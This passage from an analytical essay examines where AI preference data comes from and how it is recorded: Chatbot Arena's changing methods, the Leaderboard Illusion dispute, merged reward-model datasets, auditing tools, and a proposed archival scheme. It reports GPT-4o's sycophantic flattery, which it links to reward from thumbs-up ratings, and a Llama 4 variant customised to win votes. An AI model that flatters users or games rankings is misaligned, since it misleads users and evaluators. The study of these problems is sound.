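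The voters are also largely unknown. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, reports 13,000 IP addresses in its description of the first public release, *chatbot_arena_conversations*, but a family can share an address and one person can use several. An outsider can't rule out that some voters work for companies whose models are ranked.

Commissioned labels arrive in deliveries, and a contract eventually ends. Voting on Arena never closes, so the only boundaries between rounds are the dates on which the operators changed something. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which has covered changes in method since July 2025, lists many of them:

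| Date | Change | Effect or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Limit on votes from the most repeated prompts | Removes about 10% of votes |
| July 2025 | Stronger filter for prompts that expose a model's identity | Flags under 4% of votes |
| September 2025 | Filter for people with statistically anomalous voting patterns | Removes arbitrary votes; no count |
| January 2026 | Rebuilt data pipeline applies filters more consistently | "Minimal" changes in ranking |
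| May 2026 | Votes from interrupted one-model chats now count | More votes, with longer and harder prompts |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards use only votes from 1 July onwards | None |

Neither Anthropic nor Meta published anything comparable for its own comparisons. The May 2026 entry is the most informative. Arena had been turning 10% of its one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. It found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when an earlier answer came from the same company. It then estimated both effects and corrected the scores for them. In the July 2026 entry, Arena excludes votes but does not explain why.

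The limit on repeated prompts makes sense for a ranking but discards unusual evidence. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for one of the public releases, notes that Arena prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. The few very common prompts therefore best show how different people judge answers to the same request, but they are also the prompts most heavily removed by the limit.

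Arena's changelog also does not always record changes to its written policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, allowed the provider of a public model to choose its system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's message. By October, the successor document, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentioned this. The changelog has no entry for the removal, so an outsider can't tell whether Arena ended the practice or only deleted the sentence.

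### Who holds the votes and what the public gets

The full record now belongs to a company, Arena, which sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The custodian therefore has a financial interest in good relations with the companies that an auditor might want to investigate. This is a reason to want someone else to check the votes, though it isn't evidence of bias.

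The public share of the votes has shrunk. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made 33,000 conversations public when the site had about 53,000 votes. In July 2025, the operators, then called LMArena (2025), released 140,000 conversations from the preceding three months, equal to about 0.2% of the votes Arena had by mid-2026. The announcement describes the contents in detail but doesn't explain how LMArena chose the conversations.

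The 2025 release also shows how much the interface can affect votes. On 27 May, about halfway through the period it covers, LMArena began letting people continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then received the winning answer as part of their context. About 30% of votes under the new design came after the first in a session. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later votes, but less so when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. A later vote therefore partly reflects how well a model continues another model's work.

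LMArena included each vote's position in the session, which makes this analysis possible. But its list of key fields has neither the anonymised voter number nor the timestamp that LMSYS supplied in 2023. Without a voter number, nobody can test whether a person votes consistently from one session to the next.

The votes Arena has released allow only a limited check of its leaderboard, though Arena claims in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Outsiders can run Arena's open-source ranking code on these votes, but a mismatch with the published ranking could come from an error or from Arena's choice of which votes to release, and a match wouldn't show that the withheld votes were sound. Arena has also released the history of its leaderboards, which contains the scores but not the votes used to calculate them. Arena could allow a stronger check by publishing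 a random sample of votes with the sampling rule, or by letting an independent auditor run the code on all the votes.

### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

Model providers see more of the votes than the public does, and some providers see much more than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this inequality in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combining several sources that cover 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that interest.

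Their main complaint is about private testing. Providers can enter unreleased models under codenames, see how each one scores, and publish only the score of the version they release. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Suppose that $N$ versions are equally good. Their estimated scores $\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N$ will still differ by chance, and the highest will on average be too high:

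$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

To demonstrate this, the team entered the same Cohere model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but a provider who can pick the better score benefits from that noise.

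How much a provider benefits depends on the number of votes. The margins in Cohere's test were about 21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would be expected to score roughly 20 points too high. Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes is compatible with this, because more votes mean less noise. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave larger but inconsistent gains, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena rightly points out that these figures depend on how much the team assumed the versions would vary. Some of the gain would be real, since testing helps a provider find its best model.

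Arena also says the bias disappears as new votes arrive. But if it pools all the votes, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes falls only to 5.5 points after another 3,000. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled such scores "preliminary" until a model has enough post-release votes. Excluding the pre-release votes would remove the bias.

The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Arena points to a March 2024 post in which LMSYS (2024) mentioned working with "open-source and commercial model providers" on preview testing. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several versions, which the existing policy evidently had not made clear. Arena denies favouring large companies and says Cohere ran nine pre-release tests in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

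The dispute over access to data is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena objected that the critics put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. The paper counts models whose weights alone are public separately, at 29.7%, and the two figures total 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

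Access also depends on who hosts the model. A provider that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it, whereas one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by training a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps with prompts like Arena's, but not how much a model would rise in the live ranking.

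LMArena made some changes in response to its critics. They had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired models had only 47. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retirements from June 2025. But Arena has not adopted the critics' first recommendation, to publish every private score. Providers still receive those scores privately, so an auditor can't see how many versions lost before one was published.

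Even a model's published name can mislead readers about which version users voted on. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters and that differed from the public release. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena operators' response that Meta "should have made it clearer". The operators released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection, and Arena now requires written confirmation that a model tested shortly before its release is the same one the public will get.

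### How thumbs-up data contributed to a flattering model

In the same month, OpenAI had a problem involving feedback that only it could see. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which by then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

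*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several differently weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

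An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If the user signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, training favours flattery when

$$0.6\,w > 0.4\,(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.4$$

In this comparison, the ratings do no visible harm until they exceed that weight, at which point the preferred answer changes. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

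OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its findings an "early assessment" and reported no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first account, blames too much focus on short-term feedback more confidently than the later account does.

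User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and the results were good on measures that included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass.

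### Would better records have stopped the launch?

A thumbs-up is less informative than a comparison, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. Interpreting it takes several facts that a good contextual record would have held:

- what share of answers received a rating, and how many ratings came from the most active users
- how the buttons looked, and what OpenAI asked people after they clicked
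- which model version wrote the answer, and whether it drew on memory or the user's custom instructions
- how OpenAI converted clicks into rewards, and with what weight
- why OpenAI added the signal, and what objections staff raised.

OpenAI may have had much of this information internally, but its account doesn't give these details, so outsiders can't judge whether the ratings came from typical users or a small, enthusiastic group.

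Better records probably wouldn't have changed the decision to launch. OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the people deciding on the launch knew of the testers' doubts. They gave this evidence too little weight. Records describing the thumbs data as a measure of immediate approval might have prompted someone to ask for a more independent test, but wouldn't have required anyone to run one. OpenAI's later commitment to let qualitative concerns block a launch addresses that failure more directly.

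The records would have been more useful afterwards. With the ratings, their weights and each change to the training process on file, OpenAI could have retrained the model without the new signal and measured the difference. An outside auditor with the same records could have checked OpenAI's explanation.

### How often people prefer agreement

Many researchers blame sycophancy on human feedback in general because they think annotators like answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, all described above. They distinguished sycophancy from warranted agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right.

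They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, 41,783 in all. A language model then judged whether each claim was valid and scored each answer's agreeability from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a trial on 299 examples, the model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human raters in 92% of cases. The "gap" below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

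| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comes entirely from ties. When the answers differed in agreeability, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This preference is real but weak, and some of it is justified. For valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

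The gap for invalid claims about morality or personal relationships is more worrying. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes for the user were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while in HH-RLHF the gap shrank from 12.5 at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. A developer who audited only the overall averages would miss these differences.

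Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each project collected its labels helps explain them. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may have more reason to enjoy being told they are right. But the answers also differed, since Arena usually pairs different models, while Community Alignment's researchers had one model write deliberately varied answers. To separate the two explanations, both kinds of annotator would have to judge the same answers. The paper also describes HH-RLHF's annotators as choosing the more helpful answer, which is true only of the helpfulness comparisons.

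None of the three datasets contains thumbs ratings, so the study can't establish how strongly ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery. Its results do support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Anyone auditing users' ratings would therefore need to know what personal information was in the model's context when it wrote each answer.

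## Merged preference datasets and the tracing of their sources

Bhattacharjee and colleagues could compare HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment because they kept the three datasets separate. Teams that train reward models on public data usually download many datasets, convert each one to rows with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and shuffle the rows together. The resulting file can combine paid annotators' choices, strangers' votes and a language model's scores, and a row may not show which of these it records.

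### Two mixtures

The RLHFlow mixture is one of the better-documented examples. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built it from ten public datasets:

| Component | Prompts | Pairs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,591 | 340,025 | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 76,086 | 161,927 | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,092 | 115,396 | Annotators' choices |
| SHP | 31,003 | 93,301 | Reddit users' votes |
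| CodeUltraFeedback | 9,938 | 50,156 | GPT-3.5 |
| HelpSteer | 8,592 | 37,131 | Annotators' scores for single answers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 6,975 | 26,874 | Experts' comparisons |
| Capybara | 14,740 | 14,811 | GPT-4 |
| OpenOrca | 6,791 | 6,926 | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-Math | 2,352 | 2,418 | GPT-4 |

The labels for 272,702 of the 848,965 pairs (32%) came from people, and the rest came from OpenAI's models. The human labels also vary in kind. In SHP, people wrote both texts, and the "chosen" one is a Reddit comment that got more than twice the score of the other. HelpSteer's annotators rated answers one at a time on five qualities and never directly compared the two answers in a pair.

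UltraFeedback supplies 40% of the pairs but only 19% of the prompts, while HH-RLHF supplies 14% of the pairs and 34% of the prompts. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and Dong and colleagues made every possible pair from them except ties, which gives up to six pairs per prompt. This formatting decision more than doubled the weight of UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, and someone with only the merged file would not see it.

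Dong and colleagues removed about 10% of the data and published their filtering script. The sources are also public, so an outsider can rerun the script and see what it removed. The paper describes its sources less precisely. It labels one component only "HH-RLHF", but the mixture takes 115,396 pairs from that dataset, about as many as the dataset's helpfulness training file contains, which suggests that the mixture leaves out the harmlessness comparisons.

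A later paper, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), lists the same 115,396 pairs as "HH-RLHF-Helpful", which is probably right. But it lists only eight components of the mixture, omitting CodeUltraFeedback and Argilla-Math, and does not say whether its team dropped them. In less than a year and a half, two papers had described the same public dataset differently.

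The labels also affect data outside the mixture. Dong and colleagues couldn't afford human raters for further rounds of RLHF, so they trained a reward model on the mixture and used it to score new answers. They call this an approximation of human feedback, though about two-thirds of the reward model's training labels came from GPT.

SynPref-40M, from the company Skywork AI, is nearly fifty times as large. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They began with eight rounds on about a million pairs. Annotators checked some pairs, called "gold", and language models labelled others, called "silver", when given similar gold examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. They then looked for unchecked pairs similar to those the model got wrong and sent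 them for labelling in the next round.

The second stage was fully automated. If the reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the pair stayed unchanged. Language models decided most of the remaining cases. A separate reward model, trained only on gold data, provided another check.

Even the label "gold" needs explaining, because annotators could consult search engines and language models as long as they made the final judgement themselves. Liu and colleagues still count this as human annotation. Their experiment suggests that such conditions matter a great deal, but a metadata field that records only "human" would not distinguish them. Annotations based only on the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while annotations made with the full protocol and its tools raised it by 3.2 points.

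The team also reversed the labels on some of the 14 million rejected pairs, swapping the chosen and rejected answers, and trained an experimental model on these as well. That model's average score was 88.6, against 85.8 for the version without them. The reversals seem to have corrected real errors, at least as the benchmarks define them. But a reversed row looks exactly like an original one. If a person made the first label, the row now records a choice that person did not make, and by Duranti's definition it is no longer an authentic record of their judgement. Keeping the old label beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change, would solve this.

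### Does the rule against mixing make sense here?

Archivists keep one creator's records apart from another's partly because mixing them can make their origins hard to trace. After the French Revolution, the national archives held papers from many abolished institutions. Armand-Gaston Camus and Pierre Daunou, who ran the archives in turn, had staff pull out documents of historical interest and arrange them by subject. A charter from an abbey could end up next to one from a royal office, with both separated from the neighbouring papers that explained them. Later archivists had to work out where each document came from, sometimes without success.

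Much of that damage happens because a sheet of paper can be in only one place, whereas copying a comparison into a mixture leaves the original dataset intact. A ban on mixing would also keep engineers from exposing a reward model to more kinds of request than any one dataset contains, which is the purpose of mixing. Dong and colleagues' reward model scored 87.8 on safety and 86.4 on reasoning with the full mixture, while an earlier one trained on four datasets scored 55.0 and 62.4. The newer model also started from a different language model, so the data can't account for all of the improvement, but the additional safety, mathematics and coding pairs very likely helped.

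Merged datasets should keep the part of the rule that requires tracking whose records they contain. Each row needs the name and version of its source and its identifier there, and someone has to preserve the unmixed originals. An auditor can then use those fields to separate the mixture into its sources. The reward model doesn't use these fields, but engineers will want them if a component turns out to be faulty and has to be removed.

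A source field is not enough to decide whether two datasets should be combined for training. If their annotators had opposite preferences, combining them causes the same problem as combining annotation rounds with different instructions, however good the records are. Finding such conflicts requires examining the content of the datasets.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what a preference dataset rewards without deciding in advance what to look for. It works as follows:

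1. **Subtract the answers.** An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other leaves a representation of how the two answers differ.
2. **Find recurring differences.** A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from only a few active features, learns 32 features for the dataset. On average, four are active for any pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value that B does.
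3. **Describe them.** A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. **Bring in the labels.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning.

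For feature $z_j$ and a difference in length $\ell_\Delta$, the regression is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

The length term is needed because people often prefer longer answers, and without it many features would just be proxies for length. The team converts $\beta_j$ into a percentage-point change in win rate.

The first three steps, which don't use the labels, show which preferences a dataset could measure, since annotators can't express a preference between answers that don't differ. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM used 21 models, and their answers tend to differ in tone and in whether the model engages with a question about abortion or religion. In Community Alignment, one model wrote deliberately varied answers, which differ more in what they recommend.

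Preference datasets often conflict, so pooling them trains a reward model on contradictory preferences. In HH-RLHF, answers that engage with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lose 14 points. In Arena, answers that refuse a request lose 31 points, the largest effect of any feature there. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values for this feature, they found that refusing was usually right and that the voters had chosen unsafe content. Jokes also help an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

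To test a remedy, the team reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a difference in percentage points that the paper's headline figure gives as +37%. Performance on other subjects didn't change significantly. Random guessing would get 25%, so training on the original votes had made the model prefer unsafe answers. Training on the corrected votes made it better than chance, but it was still wrong more than half the time.

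The team also recalculated Arena's model ranking with the reversed votes, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The case for relabelling is weaker here than for training data. A developer can choose not to train on some preferences, but a ranking with reversed votes no longer shows what the voters preferred. Publishing it separately as a safety-adjusted ranking would avoid confusing the two.

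### Feedback Forensics

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a list of traits instead, such as being more concise, more polite or more confident. For each pair, a language model picks the answer that shows more of a trait, and the toolkit compares these picks with the human labels. Its main measure is

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

where $\kappa$ is agreement beyond chance, from −1 to 1, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the language model could pick one answer over the other.

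In 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, voters most favoured structured formatting (strength 0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Refusing to answer had a strength of only −0.05. This is compatible with the 31-point penalty because strength measures how much a trait matters across the whole dataset. For example, if exactly one answer was a refusal in 10% of pairs, and voters picked the refusal in a quarter of those, $\kappa$ would be −0.5 and strength −0.05. An auditor looking for rare but serious problems should therefore check $\kappa$ and relevance separately.

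A preset list of traits makes datasets and models easy to compare but can miss traits nobody thought to include. The toolkit can also generate traits automatically, using an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Movva and colleagues compared that method with their own on five datasets. They tested the top 50 features from each method and found that 43 of their own significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from the older method. The older method also missed the preference for unsafe answers in Arena. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method against a competing one, but missing that preference is a serious omission.

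Feedback Forensics comes close to recovering lost provenance in one result. Findeis and colleagues took the answers that the Arena operators had released from Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick, gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets of answers. The Arena version was more verbose in almost every pair (0.97) and more enthusiastic nearly as often (0.95). The answers alone were enough to show that voters had judged a different model from the one Meta released.

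### What the content can't reveal

That comparison worked because someone had kept the model's name with each answer. Without the names, an auditor could have seen that some answers were wordier than others but not that they came from two versions of one model.

An auditor can learn even less from the content about who judged the pairs. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every pair. All of them favoured much the same traits. The strength of the preference for verbosity was about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. These differences can be seen only because the dataset identifies the type of judge. An auditor who found 0.37 in a file that didn't identify its judges could not tell whether they were people.

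The instructions given to annotators are equally hard to recover. Movva and colleagues write that HH-RLHF's annotators prefer answers that deflect unethical requests. The labels do favour such answers, but the annotators were asked to pick the more harmful answer. The pattern therefore reflects what annotators recognised as harmful and what Anthropic wanted, which may not match what the annotators would have preferred as users.

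Other patterns are also easy to misinterpret. In Community Alignment, answers that stress sustainability lose 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Their method finds correlations, and they recommend treating each feature as a starting point for reading the data.

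The features also explain some datasets better than others. According to Movva and colleagues' appendix, the features achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting labels on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. This is the lowest result, even though HH-RLHF most needs this kind of help because its rows carry so little context. The team also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, which make up much of a mixture like RLHFlow. Content analysis also can't recover preferences from deleted rows.

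Reading the content works best alongside records. Community Alignment numbers its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while a strong majority prefer lists. Without annotator numbers, the minority's choices would look like noise.

### Reconstructing where datasets came from

When a mixture doesn't name its sources, an auditor can try to trace them from outside. The largest such effort by expert review is the Data Provenance Initiative, a collaboration of machine-learning and legal researchers. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues traced the sources, creators, licences and later uses of more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. The project also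 built a tool for filtering datasets by these properties. Maemura's complaint that the project reduces provenance to lineage and rights holders still holds, but merged datasets tend to lose their lineage in particular.

Two teams automated much of this work in 2026. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read dataset pages, papers, code repositories and blog posts. For each dataset, the models listed its apparent sources, how it used them, the supporting evidence and their confidence, then did the same for each source. Starting from 83 popular datasets, mostly collections of instructions and answers, the team built a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

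The graph shows overlaps that a list of direct sources would not. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes both the older dataset self_instruct and Alpaca, which already contains material from self_instruct, so 46% of the rows in open-instruct-v1 are redundant. A mixture of preference datasets can include the same labels twice in this way, which doubles their weight.

Li and colleagues sent low-confidence links to experts but don't report how many of the 971 links are wrong. Errors would add up along a chain. If each link were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of four would be entirely right 81% of the time and a chain of nine, the greatest depth in the graph, 63%. At least one date is wrong, since the paper dates FineWeb, a web corpus released in 2024, to September 2021. The system deletes links whose source is newer than the dataset built from it, so a wrong date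 can remove a dataset's real sources. Checking 100 randomly chosen links by hand would have given readers a useful estimate of the error rate. If that check found no mistakes, the rate would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced individual mathematics problems used in a kind of training that checks answers automatically. They gave each problem a hash and searched the datasets in order of release to find where it first appeared. When a problem had no exact match, they looked for similar wording and checked the candidates by hand. They attributed over 99.7% of 1.45 million entries to 20 original sources. This figure measures coverage, and the paper does not report what share of the attributions were wrong.

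Reading documentation and matching content can each find sources that the other misses. Documentation can connect a rewritten dataset to its source, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, this fails if the makers didn't mention the source or hid it. Matching can reveal an undeclared source, but only if the text is still recognisable and the source is available for comparison. An auditor could match the prompts and answers in a preference mixture in the same way, but not the labels, because a choice between A and B has no wording to match. If a mixture contains a known pair with the opposite label, matching can show that someone either reversed the label or collected a new judgement, but it can't show which of these happened.

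### Benchmark questions passed down the line

Both teams used lineage to look for contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions end up in training data. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Li and colleagues found that Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems (37.95%) in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. These problems make up only about 0.1% of the dataset's 1.3 million examples. Caco's makers introduced the problems indirectly by using DeepScaleR and Big-Math, two datasets that contained 79% and 58% of the benchmark.

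Li and colleagues confirmed this finding by searching for exact copies of the problems, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the graph. Their search would miss reworded problems, so the finding is a minimum. Huang and colleagues, who also counted close paraphrases, found 36,148 leaked entries across the datasets they studied. In their tests, models trained on data with such entries removed did slightly better on average.

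Preference datasets can also contain benchmark questions. UltraFeedback, the largest component of the RLHFlow mixture, includes 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, along with GPT-4's scores for several answers to each. Dong and colleagues mention TruthfulQA among UltraFeedback's sources and then use it as one of the benchmarks for their finished model. The reward model that guided the training had therefore probably learned which answers to those questions GPT-4 rated highly, so the model's TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of truthfulness. The paper names both the source and the benchmark, but nobody was required to compare them. If each row had a source field, a script could make that comparison before every evaluation.

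### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Lineage also matters when a dataset's makers withdraw it. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers for *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021) and found that researchers kept using this dataset and others derived from it. Copies were still available elsewhere, and Microsoft's explanation that the research challenge was over gave people little reason to stop.

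The non-profit LAION handled a later withdrawal better. In December 2023, it took down LAION-5B, a huge list of links to images, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse material in it. LAION published a cleaned version in 2024. It couldn't force people with old copies to delete the same entries, but they could easily use the cleaned version to identify and delete them.

Text collected for chatbots circulates in the same way. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The team that trained the chatbot Vicuna on these conversations in 2023 declined to publish the data, but an anonymous account put a filtered copy of ShareGPT conversations on the hosting site Hugging Face. That copy is now among the three most reused general-purpose datasets in Li and colleagues' graph. UltraFeedback also took prompts from ShareGPT, so some ShareGPT users'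 questions are probably in the RLHFlow mixture. Users who wanted their questions removed would be unlikely to look there.

If Anthropic withdrew HH-RLHF, its comparisons would remain in every mixture that includes them. Besides recording the withdrawal, Anthropic could publish hashes of the withdrawn rows at the dataset's permanent address. Maintainers could then find those rows even in a mixture with no source field, if nobody had altered the text. For a withdrawal on privacy grounds, each hash should cover a whole row, because a short passage is easier to guess and confirm against its hash.

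## A record-keeping scheme for labels collected in rounds

Tracing a merged dataset back to its sources may not reveal who judged each pair or under which instructions. Only the developer and its data company can record those facts, and they have to do it as the labels come in. The scheme below is one way to do this. It is a new combination of parts of the archival standards, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

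### Where a series begins and ends

In this scheme, the fonds is the developer's whole feedback programme, including instructions, contracts and correspondence as well as comparisons. The fonds is divided into series, and the developer opens a new series whenever the instructions, the annotator pool or the models change. Each series contains batches, such as a week's delivery from a data company, and each batch contains individual comparisons.

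A round can contain several series, for example if the developer revises the instructions halfway through. Series can also overlap in time, as when Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under different instructions. PRISM would have one series. HH-RLHF would have about nine, with two from each of the first two tranches and about five from the online tranche, whose models changed roughly weekly. Changes to Anthropic's guidance and annotators would add more.

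Two rules keep the number of series manageable without hiding anything:

- **Pools.** People join and leave every week, so the developer defines a pool by how it recruits, tests and pays people. A new entrance test opens a new series, but a new recruit doesn't, because each label carries its annotator's number.
- **Instructions.** Any change of wording counts, because a developer who decides which changes matter is making a judgement that the auditor wants to check. Advice in chat counts too. Anthropic's daily Slack discussions could have opened a new series every day, so a developer would do better to collect its answers to annotators' questions and issue them weekly as a new version.

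The definition excludes prompts because they change constantly. Each row already contains its prompt, and the developer can file any requests for new kinds of prompt with the instructions.

### What the developer records

| Record | Contents | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text and task screens of every version, dates, who approved the change and why | Rules in Records in Contexts |
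| Annotator pools | Recruiter, countries, tests, pay, consent terms, policy on AI tools | Agents in Records in Contexts |
| Models | Exact versions, sampling settings, system prompts, how the software chose which answers to show | Mechanisms in Records in Contexts |
| Event log | Date, person or program responsible, files and row counts before and after | Events in PREMIS |
| Appraisal register | Rows kept or dropped, the rule, the reasons, a sample of the dropped rows | ISAD(G) and ISO 15489 |

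Most facts stay the same throughout a series, so the developer records them once. Each row needs only its series number, the annotator's number, the time, the model behind each answer, the answers' positions on the screen and the full rating, including its strength.

Nobody edits an old version of the instructions or an old label to match a new rule. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) describes a small example from another discipline. Its team revised the annotation protocol and renamed two fields, but left both the old and new spellings in the corpus and recorded the differences as notes. The team also recorded which version of Claude had drafted the annotations for each source.

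The reasons for a change are at least as important as its date. Coyne observes that developers' technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons for how they chose, instructed and checked annotators, and sometimes none. A reason recorded on the day of the change is harder to adjust later to fit the results.

The event log covers capture, filtering, relabelling, merging, training and deletion. The number of rows captured, minus the number removed, must equal the number left. This check can reveal a discrepancy like the one in HH-RLHF's helpfulness counts on the day it arises.

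### The appraisal register

Archaeologists have a similar problem with discarded data because they can't repeat an excavation. The Archaeology Data Service's *Selection and appraisal of data* tells them to record why they kept or destroyed each dataset and to retain those records permanently. It also advises making these decisions at the highest level of grouping that gives justifiable results, because nobody can appraise large volumes of data record by record. For preference data, one entry in the register can therefore cover all the rows that a filter removed from a batch.

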